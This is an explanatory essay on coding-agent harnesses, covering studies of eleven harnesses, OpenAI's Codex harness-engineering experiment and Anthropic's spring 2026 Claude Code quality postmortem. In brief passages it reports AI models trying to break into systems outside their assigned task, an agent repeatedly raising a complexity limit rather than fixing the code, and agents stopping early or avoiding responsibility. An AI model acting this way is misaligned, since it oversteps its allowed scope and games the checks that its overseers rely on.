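The conclusion also depends on defining the task narrowly, as a benchmark does when it counts only whether the final tests pass. An agent that deleted an unrelated folder while making a correct fix could still get full marks, but its user would hardly call the job a success. Some of the extra code, such as Pi's protection against half-written files and Hermes's requirement for evidence, plausibly helps with completion too. The researchers say nobody has yet established whether production harnesses do better than minimal ones under matched conditions.

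Some apparent safeguards have no code behind them. The description of OpenCode's editing tool includes a warning that the tool will return an error if the model has not read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues looked for code that tracks which files the model has read and found none. The warning may still make the model more careful, but nothing enforces it, so an engineer who counted it as a safeguard would be relying on the model to comply.

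### Three months of growth

The researchers had kept copies of eight of the eleven harnesses from a study in April 2026, so they could measure how the programs changed. Codex grew 80% in one quarter, from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million. Mistral Vibe grew 77%, from 35,600 lines to 63,000. Volunteers had taken over Aider, one of the oldest coding agents, and it received only 18 sets of changes. Teams also removed code, in some cases because newer models no longer needed it.

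Even mini-SWE-agent now has a time limit and stops after several malformed replies in a row. These small additions handle failures that the original loop would have repeated until it ran out of steps or money.

Much of the growth came from copying. Codex adopted Claude Code's names for the events that can trigger a user's script, and added a feature that imports Claude Code sessions and settings. Comments in Hermes's source code credit OpenCode for its method of matching edits to files. In April, only Claude Code held back tool descriptions until the model needed them. By July, Codex had its own version, and so did Hermes, which was new to the study. A team starting today can read most of these designs in public code, so it can write a good harness faster than the first teams could.

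Line counts miss some important changes in what an agent will do to a user's project. Mistral Vibe's prompt used to forbid the model from committing code (recording a change in the project's history). By July, Mistral had edited a few sentences of the prompt, deleting that rule and telling the model how to write a commit.

The researchers also had to correct their April conclusion that size and sandboxing went together. At the time, the two largest harnesses were also the two with their own sandboxes for all three operating systems. Hermes and OpenCode, which the researchers added in July, are both very large and have no such sandbox.

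### Why none of the eleven uses a framework

Barbaste and colleagues searched about four million lines of code for LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI and about a dozen other agent frameworks, and found that none of the eleven harnesses uses one to run its agent. Even Gemini CLI does not use Google's own framework. The result surprised the researchers, who spent several weeks looking for hidden uses before accepting it. They found two borderline cases. Aider can install a framework to answer questions about its own manual, and OpenCode uses another company's library to communicate with models but has its own agent loop.

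The researchers' explanation is close to Horthy's complaint that frameworks hide the prompts and replies engineers need to see. When an agent changes real source code, a hidden fault such as a silently altered prompt can cause more trouble than the framework saves.

They add that harnesses have started to do the job of frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer the harnesses behind Claude Code and Codex as libraries that developers can build into other programs. LangChain has also released its own harness.

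The researchers inferred the explanation from the code, without interviewing the engineers. Another plausible explanation is that most of these teams want full control of the harness because it is their product, or a large part of it. An insurance company that wants to automate approvals is not selling a harness. Most of Pan and colleagues' survey respondents with deployed agents used a framework. The eleven harnesses show that specialists can do without frameworks, but the researchers go further and advise anyone who builds a coding agent to avoid them.

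All eleven agents search code for exact words and file names, using the same sort of search programs that programmers have used for decades. None of them searches by similarity of meaning, a technique many other AI products use to find relevant documents.

### The same model in different harnesses

The study can't say how much a harness affects results. For that, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change what surrounds it.

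In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents improve a harness automatically. They started with a harness that had a single command-line tool and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 throughout. In each round, one agent attempted every task at least twice, another worked out why attempts had failed, and a third edited the harness and predicted which tasks would improve. In the next round, the system checked the predictions and undid edits that had not helped. Over ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

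The researchers then put each kind of improvement into the original harness on its own:

| Harness | Success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with one command-line tool | 69.7% | |
| New tools only | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| New middleware only | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| Long-term memory only | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| New system prompt only | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All four | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The tools consisted of a 1,364-line replacement for the plain command line, which also showed the model relevant hints from nearby files. The middleware, code that runs between the steps of the loop, forced a final check before the agent could finish. The memory held 12 lessons from earlier attempts. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, had gained 79 lines of general working rules. Those rules depended on the other improvements, which may be why they did harm alone.

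The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. Several of the improvements pushed the model towards the same last-minute checks, and on long tasks repeating them used up its time. The editing agent predicted about half of the tasks that improved after an edit, but only 11% of those that got worse. Engineers also have trouble predicting what a change will break, which is why they rerun old tests after making one.

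These gains are small in absolute terms. One task is worth 1.1 points, so the middleware's effect amounts to about two tasks. The biggest gain came from a dozen written lessons rather than program code. The agents had learned those lessons on the same 89 tasks used for the final score, so the score may overstate how much the lessons would help on new tasks.

A fairer test is how the finished harness does on tasks it has never met. On SWE-bench Verified it solved 75.6%, against 75.2% for the original harness with its one tool. The difference is two tasks out of 500. It did use 12% fewer tokens, so the extra machinery saved some money. (Barbaste and colleagues cite this experiment but give the score as 71.9%, which does not match the result that Lin and colleagues report.)

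Other models gained more from the improved harness, though their gains were measured on the original 89 tasks. DeepSeek's V4 Flash rose from 51.7% to 61.8%, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus from 56.2% to 62.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 36.5% to 41.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models depend more on the harness, while stronger ones work out the same methods on their own. The results don't fully fit this explanation, because Gemini was the weakest of the three but gained the least.

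The same experiment includes three human-designed harnesses. Codex scored 71.9%, Terminus-2 62.9% and OpenCode 47.2%. If all of them ran GPT-5.4, as the comparison implies, the harness with one tool solved about two fewer tasks than Codex and about 20 more than OpenCode, which has well over half a million lines of code. The harness made a large difference here, but larger harnesses did not reliably score higher.

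*SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 50 tasks from the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed 12% of the tasks in Cursor, a commercial code editor with a built-in agent, but only 2% in OpenCode. Tian and colleagues describe this as a sixfold gap and conclude that the harness matters as much as the model.

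The sixfold gap is six completed tasks against one. The order reversed with another model, GPT-5.1, which completed three tasks in OpenCode, one in Cursor and none in Codex, its own maker's harness. Results also varied between runs of the same test. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed three, four and three tasks in three runs. The tests checked the text of each proposed change and never compiled or ran the app, so they could fail a working solution written in an unexpected form or pass a broken one. More than half of the failures involved a missing feature flag, a switch that lets the company turn a new feature on gradually. This suggests the agents often lacked knowledge of how the company works, which a harness could supply in a sentence or two.

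Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, point out that the comparison did not give each harness the same amount of computing. Some harnesses get better results by spending more, so part of what looks like better engineering can come from a bigger budget. In one case they describe, a model working as a single agent took 20 minutes and $9 to produce a broken video game. A more elaborate harness with several agents used the same model and prompt and produced a working game, but it took six hours and cost $200.

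Gertler and colleagues also collect cases with larger effects. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 21.5% of the hard tasks on the CORE-Bench benchmark in a harness written for that benchmark, and 6.7% in a general-purpose one. In a test on 169 SWE-bench problems with limited context space, one package of harness changes raised the number solved from 43 to 72. Managing the context helps much more when space is short than when the whole history fits, which helps explain why Lin and colleagues found almost no effect on SWE-bench.

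Models also now do some of the work that harnesses used to do. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) describes how developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the model itself. A 100-line loop can be short today because the model has already learned to look for bugs and check fixes. The paper therefore treats performance as a property of the model and harness together, and on this view a benchmark score reported under the model's name alone is incomplete.

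Safety can depend on the pairing even more than success does. In preliminary experiments that Gertler and colleagues cite, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to break into systems outside their assigned task. The rate could fall by more than 100-fold when the models ran with a production harness and prompt instead of the research setup. OpenAI was reporting on its own products, and the figure comes from one evaluation. But scores for completed tasks don't measure this kind of benefit, so the result is a reason not to dismiss the code that Barbaste and colleagues found irrelevant to those scores.

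### What a developer can build in a day

None of these studies measured how long an agent takes to build, but the code is a reasonable guide. Within a day, a programmer could copy mini-SWE-agent's loop, connect it to a good model and set limits on steps and cost. The result could fix real bugs, and it might be enough of a harness for someone who runs it in a container and reads every change before accepting it. To that extent, it is true that agents are quick to build.

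Barbaste and colleagues offer a slightly fuller starting point, a 90-line harness with four tools. They expect it to match mini-SWE-agent's scores but have not tested it. The harness also shows what a short program tends to miss. When the conversation gets too long, the code has the model summarize it, then keeps the standing instructions, the summary and the most recent 30% of the messages. The user's original request is near the start, so the code drops it, and the agent retains its task only if the summary mentions it. Mistral Vibe avoids this problem by putting the user's earlier messages back after each summary. The fix is short, but a developer has to know it is needed, and a quick demonstration would not run long enough to reveal the fault.

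Much of a production harness consists of such fixes and large pieces of engineering, like a sandbox for each operating system. These take more than a day to write, but a developer can import many of them by building on the libraries from Anthropic or OpenAI, and so get a well-protected agent running almost as quickly as a bare one. The libraries don't include the rules for a particular business. Codex can hold a command until somebody approves it, but the online shop still has to decide which refunds need approval, who gives it, and what happens when that person is away.

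## OpenAI's Codex experiment: building the harness instead of the code

Users of a ready-made harness still have to supply the rules and checks for their particular product. A small team at OpenAI spent five months building rules and checks of this kind and let Codex, the company's coding agent, write the product. Ryan Lopopolo, who led the team, described the experiment in OpenAI's February 2026 post *Harness engineering*, which has the same title as the later study of eleven harnesses.

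Lopopolo banned everyone on his team, including himself, from writing code. In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, he explained that they were developing agents for businesses, and he thought such agents should be able to do his own job. If he could not write code, he would have to find out what an agent needed to do that job.

The team started in late August 2025 with an empty repository (the shared store of a project's files and their history). Three engineers, later seven, described tasks in writing, and Codex wrote everything else, including the tests, the documentation and the release tools. After five months the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 changes, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day according to OpenAI. Hundreds of employees had used the product, and testers outside the company were trying it. Lopopolo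 estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

Lopopolo says in a later interview (*How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*) that the product was itself an agent, a desktop program for office work other than coding. He estimates that the repository has about 250,000 lines of Markdown (lightly formatted text), partly because an agent contains so many prompts. OpenAI's count of a million lines includes documentation, so perhaps a quarter of it was prose.

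### What the engineers did instead of coding

Lopopolo told Latent Space that for the first month and a half, the work went ten times slower than if he had done it himself. When Codex failed at a task, the engineers looked for what it lacked and had it build that first. For example, Lopopolo wanted an agent to read outage alerts in Slack, the team's chat program, but the agent had no access to it. Access required a way to handle passwords, which required a connection to the computer's secure password store, which required coding rules for handling secrets safely. For some tasks, the engineers had to go six to eight levels down before they reached something Codex could build.

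The team first put its guidance in one long instruction file. The file used up context that Codex needed for the task, made every rule look equally important, and soon went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that directs Codex to the right documents, and moved the detail into a folder of design documents, plans and manuals. Codex cannot see decisions made in meetings or chats, so the team had to record them in the folder too. Automated tests check whether the documents are current and correctly linked.

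The engineers also restricted where code could go. Each part of the product has the same six layers, from data definitions to the screens users see, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. A linter, a program that inspects source code without running it, rejects any change that breaks this rule. The error message includes instructions for Codex to fix the problem. Lopopolo says teams usually postpone such a strict structure until they have hundreds of engineers.

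Each task gets its own running copy of the product, with logs and performance measurements that Codex can search. An engineer can therefore ask for the program to start within 800 milliseconds, and Codex can measure whether it does. Codex can also click through the product, record a video of a bug, fix the bug and record the repaired version.

Agents do most of the code review. At first, the agent writing the code acted on every comment from the reviewing agent, and some changes went back and forth without being finished. The team then told the reviewing agents to lean towards accepting changes, and let the writing agent postpone or reject comments.

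Codex also copies the patterns in existing code, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They later wrote down rules for good code and scheduled agents to look for violations and propose repairs. A person can check most of these repairs in under a minute.

### From a missing timeout to a permanent check

Lopopolo often illustrates the method with a missing timeout. A program that requests data from another computer should give up after a set time, because otherwise it may wait indefinitely. He describes this as a typical fault, not as one documented incident. His accounts to Latent Space and in a June talk, which *AI Native DevCon 2026 London* transcribes, together give this sequence:

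1. An alert tells an engineer that part of the product has failed. The cause is a network request with no timeout.
2. The engineer asks Codex, in the Slack thread about the alert, to add one. This repairs the fault, but Codex could make the same mistake tomorrow.
3. In the same message, the engineer asks Codex to add a rule to the reliability documentation that every network request must have a timeout. The rule helps only if Codex reads that page before a later task.
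4. A reviewing agent receives the page and compares each proposed change with it. This catches more omissions, though a model can still overlook one.
5. Codex writes a linter rule that rejects any network request without a timeout, writes tests for the rule, and corrects the existing code. If Codex leaves out a timeout again, the check fails and the error message tells it what to add.

Engineers could have written such a linter rule at any time in the past few decades. Lopopolo says he knew of no ready-made one, even though missing timeouts have caused outages at many companies. Agents reduce the work of writing a check enough to make one worthwhile for a single kind of mistake. The check is still narrow, since a rule that only looks for a timeout would accept one of ten minutes.

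Mitchell Hashimoto, the developer of the terminal program Ghostty, had published the general principle a few days before OpenAI's post. *My AI Adoption Journey* (Hashimoto, 2026) recommends engineering a solution whenever an agent makes a mistake, so that it "never makes that mistake again". The solution can be a line in the agent's instruction file or a programmed tool, such as a script that takes screenshots or runs selected tests. Each line in Ghostty's instruction file addresses something an agent did wrong, and Hashimoto reports that the file almost completely stopped those behaviours.

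Conventional teams do something similar when they fix a bug and add a test to stop it returning. That test usually protects one feature, while the timeout rule also covers features nobody has planned yet. Latent Space's interviewer objected, however, that an engineer who makes a rule permanent may not have thought of the exceptions. Lopopolo replied that the prompts let agents push back, which works for written guidance but less well for a linter that blocks the change. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026) recommends adding a rule only after a real failure, and removing it only when a better model has made it unnecessary.

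Hashimoto knew of no accepted name for this practice and called it "harness engineering". OpenAI used the phrase in the title of its post six days later, but the body contains "harness" only once, in a mention of evaluation. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, suggested in *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* (2026) that OpenAI might have taken the term from Hashimoto. Lopopolo said in June that he had invented the term. Osmani credits another writer, Viv Trivedy, and *There Are No New Engineering Disciplines* describes the attribution as contested.

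### Guides and sensors

Böckeler then classified these measures in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026). A coding agent such as Codex comes with an inner harness from its maker, and its users can build an outer one for their own project, as the OpenAI team did. An outer harness consists of guides, which steer the agent before it acts, and sensors, which examine what it has done and help it correct itself. Böckeler calls guides and sensors computational if they are ordinary code and inferential if they depend on a model's interpretation.

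| | Ordinary code | A model's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| **Guide** | A tool that applies ready-made changes to code. At OpenAI, Codex can run scripts that start a copy of the product. | A file of coding conventions. At OpenAI, Codex works from the 100-line file and the documents it points to. |
| **Sensor** | A test that fails when code crosses a boundary between modules. OpenAI's linter enforces the six layers. | An agent with instructions for reviewing code. OpenAI's reviewing agents check changes against the reliability rules. |

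A team needs sensors to find out whether its rules worked, and guides to keep the agent from repeating its mistakes. Checks written in ordinary code use so little computing power that they can run on every change. Checks that use a model need more and give less consistent results, but they can detect problems that no simple rule describes, such as two pieces of code that do the same job in different ways.

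*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes how Böckeler tried this out by having agents rebuild an internal analytics dashboard with many sensors and hardly any guides. Böckeler had written custom linter messages that explained how to respond to a warning and allowed the agent to raise a limit slightly if simplifying the code made no sense. The agent often raised the complexity limit, although it could suggest good simplifications when asked. It did not do this with the other limits, and Böckeler later discovered that only the complexity check lacked a custom message. This was an accident in one project, but it is closer to a comparison than anything OpenAI reported, and it suggests that the wording of an error message affects what the agent does.

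### Weighing the experiment as evidence

The experiment seems at first to strongly support the claim that established engineering practice makes agents reliable, because the strict layers, linters, logs, design documents and regular clean-up it used all existed before language models. Lopopolo concludes in the post that building software "still demands discipline", though more of it now goes into the harness than into the code.

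But the team abandoned some established practices. Few checks block a merge, it often just reruns unreliable tests, and people mostly read code after it is merged. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible in a team that produces code slowly, but in his team, waiting slows the work more than correcting a mistake does. So the experiment supports many existing engineering techniques, but not applying all the usual rules unchanged.

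It is also unclear how much the techniques contributed, because no second team built the same product without them and the models were improving throughout. Lopopolo told Latent Space that output rose from about 3.5 merged changes per engineer per day to between five and ten when his colleagues returned from the winter holiday to a new model, GPT-5.2, with no other work on the repository. In the later interview he puts the increase at one or two a day. Either way, some of the speed came from the model. The number of merged changes is also a poor measure of quality, especially when agents can split work into as many changes as they like.

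All these figures come from OpenAI, which sells Codex. Böckeler noted that the company has "a vested interest in us believing in AI-maintainable code". The estimate that the work took a tenth of the time also leaves out the cost of computing. Lopopolo's team had no internal limits on its use of models, and he recommends that each engineer use a billion tokens a day. At other companies, that would cost $2,000 to $3,000 a day per engineer, which few teams could afford.

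They would also need a suitable project. Lopopolo's team started from nothing and could shape every file to suit Codex, and he warns against assuming that the results will carry over to other repositories without a similar investment. Böckeler points out that a harness is hardest to build for the old, tangled programs that need it most.

Böckeler's most serious objection is that OpenAI's measures mainly keep the code tidy and do little to show whether the product does what people want. This is slightly too harsh, since Codex did test its fixes by operating the product, and Latent Space reports that a person had to approve a brief test of the main functions before each release. But the AI Engineer conference's summary of Lopopolo's April talk says that testing of the finished program was weak at first because the agents lacked the tools and instructions to download and launch it. OpenAI's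 post lists evaluation harnesses among the things Codex wrote, but it doesn't give evaluation results or say how often the product failed.

The gap matters more because the product is an agent. A linter can check whether a request has a timeout, but not whether the agent gave an employee the right answer about last month's sales. Böckeler says no sensor can establish correctness if nobody has clearly specified what they wanted.

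Tests that an agent writes for its own code are a weak check on that code. In Böckeler's dashboard, the tests ran every statement in one file. Böckeler then used mutation testing, in which a tool introduces small faults to see whether the tests catch them, and 13 faults in that file went undetected. A broad test of the whole application had run the code without properly checking its output.

### How the code has aged

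OpenAI's team acknowledges in its post that it does not know how well the structure of such a program will hold up over years. Lopopolo's later accounts cover only months and consist of anecdotes, some encouraging. One difficult restructuring took Codex about 60 hours and 350 million tokens, with only two prompts after the first. Lopopolo thinks it would have taken him three weeks. This is some evidence that agents could still make large changes to the code. The team has also thrown away some of its harness, including the custom video and display software that let Codex operate the product, because Codex gained that ability itself.

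Other changes went badly. While the engineers were still writing down their standards, a designer used Codex to add a feature for scheduling tasks. The result was so tangled that part of the scheduler ended up in the code for the user's screen, and the team removed the whole change. The designer now builds only the visible part of a new feature, so the team can see whether people want it before engineers commit to building the rest.

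Böckeler's dashboard deteriorated in a way the linters did not prevent. When Böckeler changed how users pick a range of dates, the agent had to edit more than 40 files because it had passed the same few values separately through every level of the program. A model with detailed instructions for reviewing program structure later identified the cause.

Horthy reported that HumanLayer abandoned tens of thousands of lines of code after letting agents work under light supervision for a few months. OpenAI's team kept its much larger program and put far more work into checks and clean-up. The contrast fits the claim about discipline, but the two companies also differed in their models, budgets and products.

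Lopopolo describes another drawback for the people on the team. He told Latent Space that he had "lost track very often" of the state of the code. A colleague once had an agent replace the tool that Codex used to control the product, and Lopopolo had no idea. The team meets for 45 minutes every day, largely so that its members know what is in their own program.

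## Claude Code in spring 2026: three small changes that lowered quality

Lopopolo's colleagues sometimes changed their program without his knowledge. In spring 2026, the engineers behind Anthropic's Claude Code knew what they had changed, but not how much worse the changes had made the agent. Users had been complaining for weeks when Anthropic published a postmortem on 23 April. The postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to a lower default setting, a buggy optimisation, and two sentences added to the prompt.

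All three changes were to the harness, not the model. They also affected Claude Cowork, a related product, and the Agent SDK, the library version of the harness. Developers who called the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

### A lower default for reasoning

Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers or requests a tool, and an effort setting influences how much it writes. More reasoning generally gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. In February, Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code with effort set to high by default. For some users, the model then reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium on 4 March.

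In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort did slightly worse on most tasks and was much faster. The company announced the change in a dialog box and in the release notes, where it called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" (reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*). Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team later wrote on Hacker News, as bcherny, that the dialog let users opt out. One user replied that he had not known about the new default until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he lost about a day of work as a result. Anthropic added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium.

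Anthropic dates the reversal to 7 April, but its *Changelog* (2026) shows that the release that day restored high effort only for Team and Enterprise customers and for people using an API key or another company's cloud service. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans had to wait for a later release, which *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) lists among that week's improvements. A Max subscriber who kept using Opus 4.6 and never changed the effort setting therefore had medium effort for about seven weeks, rather than the five that the 7 April date implies.

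This was a product decision, and the code worked as intended. The developers had measured a small loss in their evaluations but misjudged how much users would mind it.

### A fault that kept discarding the model's reasoning

Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning along with the rest of the conversation, so the reasons for each edit stay available to it. Anthropic caches the processed text but clears it after a period of inactivity, so a user who returns after more than an hour has to pay to have the whole conversation processed again. In an extreme case Cherny described, the conversation was 900,000 tokens long.

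On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to make these returns cheaper and faster. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the harness was meant to remove the old reasoning from the next request, leaving less text to process, and then let reasoning build up again. Instead, after the first long break, it removed old reasoning on every turn until the user closed the program.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to repair a date calculation, goes to lunch for 90 minutes and returns with more requests:

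| When | What should have happened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First request after lunch | The harness clears the old reasoning, except for the latest block | The same |
| Second request | The harness clears nothing more, and the model sees its reasoning since lunch | The harness clears again and keeps only the latest block |
| Later requests | The reasoning continues to build up | The harness clears again each time |
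| A message sent while the model is using tools | The model keeps the reasoning behind its current work | The harness counts the message as a new turn and discards that reasoning too |

The model still had access to its edits, but not to the reasons for them. For example, it might have decided not to change a shared date function because the invoices depended on it. Two requests later, without that reasoning, it could easily change the function. Users reported that the agent was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

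The change was meant to save users' allowances, but the fault used them up faster. Each clearing changed the text, so the cached version could not be reused. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

Some customers routinely used these stale sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in recent ones.

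The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests (which run the whole program) and use by Anthropic's own staff. A conventional test that didn't involve a model could still have caught it by simulating an hour's break, sending two requests and checking that the second still contained the reasoning from the first. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

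### Two sentences about length

Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, tended to write at length. According to Anthropic, this made the model better at hard problems but also used more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, the team added instructions to the system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

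The team tested the new prompt internally for several weeks, and its evaluations showed no loss of quality. It released the prompt with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Complaints about the earlier changes had already led to an investigation, in which the engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

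Anthropic does not name the evaluation, say how many others showed no drop, or explain whether 3% means percentage points. It also says the instruction lowered quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, so the same two sentences might have been harmless in a different prompt. The instruction probably lowered quality because the model works through problems partly in the text between tool calls, and a 25-word limit leaves less room for that.

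One Reddit user claimed that the brevity instructions were still there after the reversal. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* treats the user's successful workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the user's account is weak evidence either way, because the user objected to the phrase "short and concise", not the 25-word limit, and the workaround also countered several other behaviours.

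### Why it took seven weeks

The three changes overlapped, and they affected different people:

| Dates | Default effort | Reasoning after a long break | Length limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium, at first for Max and Team subscribers | Kept | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium | Discarded on every turn | No |
| 7–9 April | High for business and API-key users, medium for Pro and Max | Discarded on every turn | No |
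| 10–15 April | As before | Cleared once | No |
| 16–19 April | As before on the older models | Cleared once | Yes |

A Max subscriber who returned to old sessions in late March had two problems at once, while a colleague who raised the effort setting and started a new session each morning had neither. Users received a new model and a new prompt on the same day, 16 April, so they could not easily tell which one had caused a change in the answers. Anthropic saw what looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

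Anthropic started looking into the reports in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual complaints. An agent's results vary from one run to the next, so some users are always unhappy. Engineers also need many runs to tell a 3% drop from chance.

Anthropic's staff often used a different version of the product for testing new features. An internal experiment with message queues made the caching fault harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed also suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so the engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

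Anthropic's internal evaluations missed the caching fault and the length limits, but they showed before release that lower effort reduced quality. InfoQ's statement that the evaluations caught none of the three changes is therefore only partly right.

*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's early replies implied first that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later that some changes were for users' benefit. Many users suspected Anthropic of rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic denies degrading its models on purpose, but told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Lower effort and shorter requests both save computing power, so the changes are as consistent with rationing as with the stated aim of reducing delays.

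### What one set of session logs showed

Before the postmortem appeared, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, posted an analysis of Claude Code's session logs on GitHub. The analysis covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026). Laurenzo concluded that Claude had moved from researching first to editing straight away, and that nobody could trust it with complex engineering.

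*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a 2026 report by the GitHub user benvanik, has identical counts, so both reports probably describe the same data. Benvanik had Claude write the report from logs of his own work on four projects. The agent read 6.6 files for every edit from 30 January to 12 February, but only 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files that the agent had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

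The postmortem confirms that users were right about a decline, and lower effort could plausibly make an agent read less before editing. But Anthropic's explanation doesn't account for most of the fall, because the ratio was already down to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the effort setting changed. Cherny pointed to another change, on 9 February, that let Opus 4.6 adjust how long it reasoned, which the postmortem doesn't mention.

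benvanik's report blames a different change, which hid the model's reasoning from users in early March. Cherny replied that this affected only the interface, and that the missing text had probably misled Claude when it analysed the logs. That is a good objection to the report's estimates of how much the model was reasoning. It does not touch the ratio of reads to edits, which comes from counting tool calls.

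The user's own work also changed. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. Some of the new work may have needed less reading or received less supervision. A script he wrote to catch the agent stopping early or avoiding responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he had added each phrase in the script after a specific incident, so the earlier zero is a weak baseline.

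The logs in Laurenzo's analysis end on 1 April, so they include the first week of the caching fault and nothing from the period of the length limits. The symptoms in the analysis therefore can't align with all three of Anthropic's causes, although InfoQ says they align closely.

Even so, based on the logs, the number of files an agent reads before each edit seems useful to monitor. An ordinary availability check would have recorded the outages that Nolan reports from this period, but not a decline in code quality. Anthropic could have counted file reads without judging whether each edit was good, and a sharp fall would at least have shown it where to look.

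### The remedies

Most of what Anthropic promised would be familiar to any team that releases software:

| Remedy | Standard practice or specific to agents? |
|---|---|
| More staff use the exact public version | Standard |
| Changes that might lower quality go out gradually, after a trial period | Standard |
| Better communication about product changes, on X and GitHub | Standard |
| New tools for reviewing and auditing changes to the prompt | Standard practice, applied to a prompt |
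| Model-specific changes apply only to the model they target | Standard in form, but needed because each model responds differently |
| A broad set of evaluations, for each model, after every change to the system prompt | Specific to agents |
| Removing prompt lines one at a time to measure their effect | Specific to agents |
| Giving the automated code reviewer more repositories to read | Specific to review by a model, but useful for any program |

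The standard measures depend partly on the others. For example, releasing a prompt to a tenth of users first helps only if the team can see that those users are getting worse code, which crash reports would not show.

Anthropic tested the last remedy on the code changes that had caused the caching fault. With the relevant repositories available, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. The engineers already knew about this bug, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the same setup would raise on harmless changes.

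The rule about model-specific changes is an addition to CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions that Claude reads when it works on the code. In Böckeler's terms, this is a guide, so it can't block a change that Claude failed to restrict.

By October the team had a longer sequence of checks. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes automated tests, separate model reviews for bugs and security, and approval by up to two people depending on the risk. New features start behind a switch so that engineers can turn them off quickly, and Anthropic's staff use them before customers do. Between June and September the number of code changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the figure leaves out problems the team hasn't noticed, as it would have left out the effort setting for its first five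 weeks.

### An application's faults or an agent's?

Willison concluded that "the models themselves were not to blame", and the evidence supports him. The same models kept working normally for developers who called them directly, and Anthropic fixed the problems by releasing new versions of the harness. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes a wider pattern of users blaming the model for faults in the tools or infrastructure around it.

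The caching fault best supports the view that an agent is an application. A step that should have run once ran every time, which is a familiar kind of software bug, and a short conventional test would have exposed it. The effort setting also fits this view, because companies have long had to choose defaults that trade speed against quality, and have sometimes chosen badly.

The length limits are much harder to explain this way, because no part of the program malfunctioned. A conventional test could confirm that the sentences were in the prompt, or count the words between tool calls, but the agent could pass both tests while the code it wrote got worse. A reviewer could not have traced the effect by reading the change either, since no line of code connects a word limit to a badly fixed bug. Anthropic found the connection only by removing the lines from the prompt and measuring the effect.

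Defenders of the application view can reasonably answer that software teams have long used experiments to test changes whose effects they can't predict from the code. A retailer, for example, shows new checkout wording to some customers and compares the results to see whether it reduces sales. But an agent's developers have more to measure. The retailer knows it wants to protect sales, while a sentence in a coding agent's prompt might affect any of the tasks users bring to it. Several weeks of evaluations didn't detect the drop in quality because they covered too few of those tasks.

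The case supports applying conventional software discipline to agents, provided that it covers the parts that don't look like code. A sentence in the prompt, a default effort level and a rule about how much reasoning to send back can each change what the agent does, so each needs a recorded version, a reviewer and a way to undo it. The team also has to record which model it tested them with. Once Anthropic knew the length limits were harmful, it could remove them in a single release. A history of the prompt makes such changes easy to undo, but the team still needs another way to find out which line is causing the problem.

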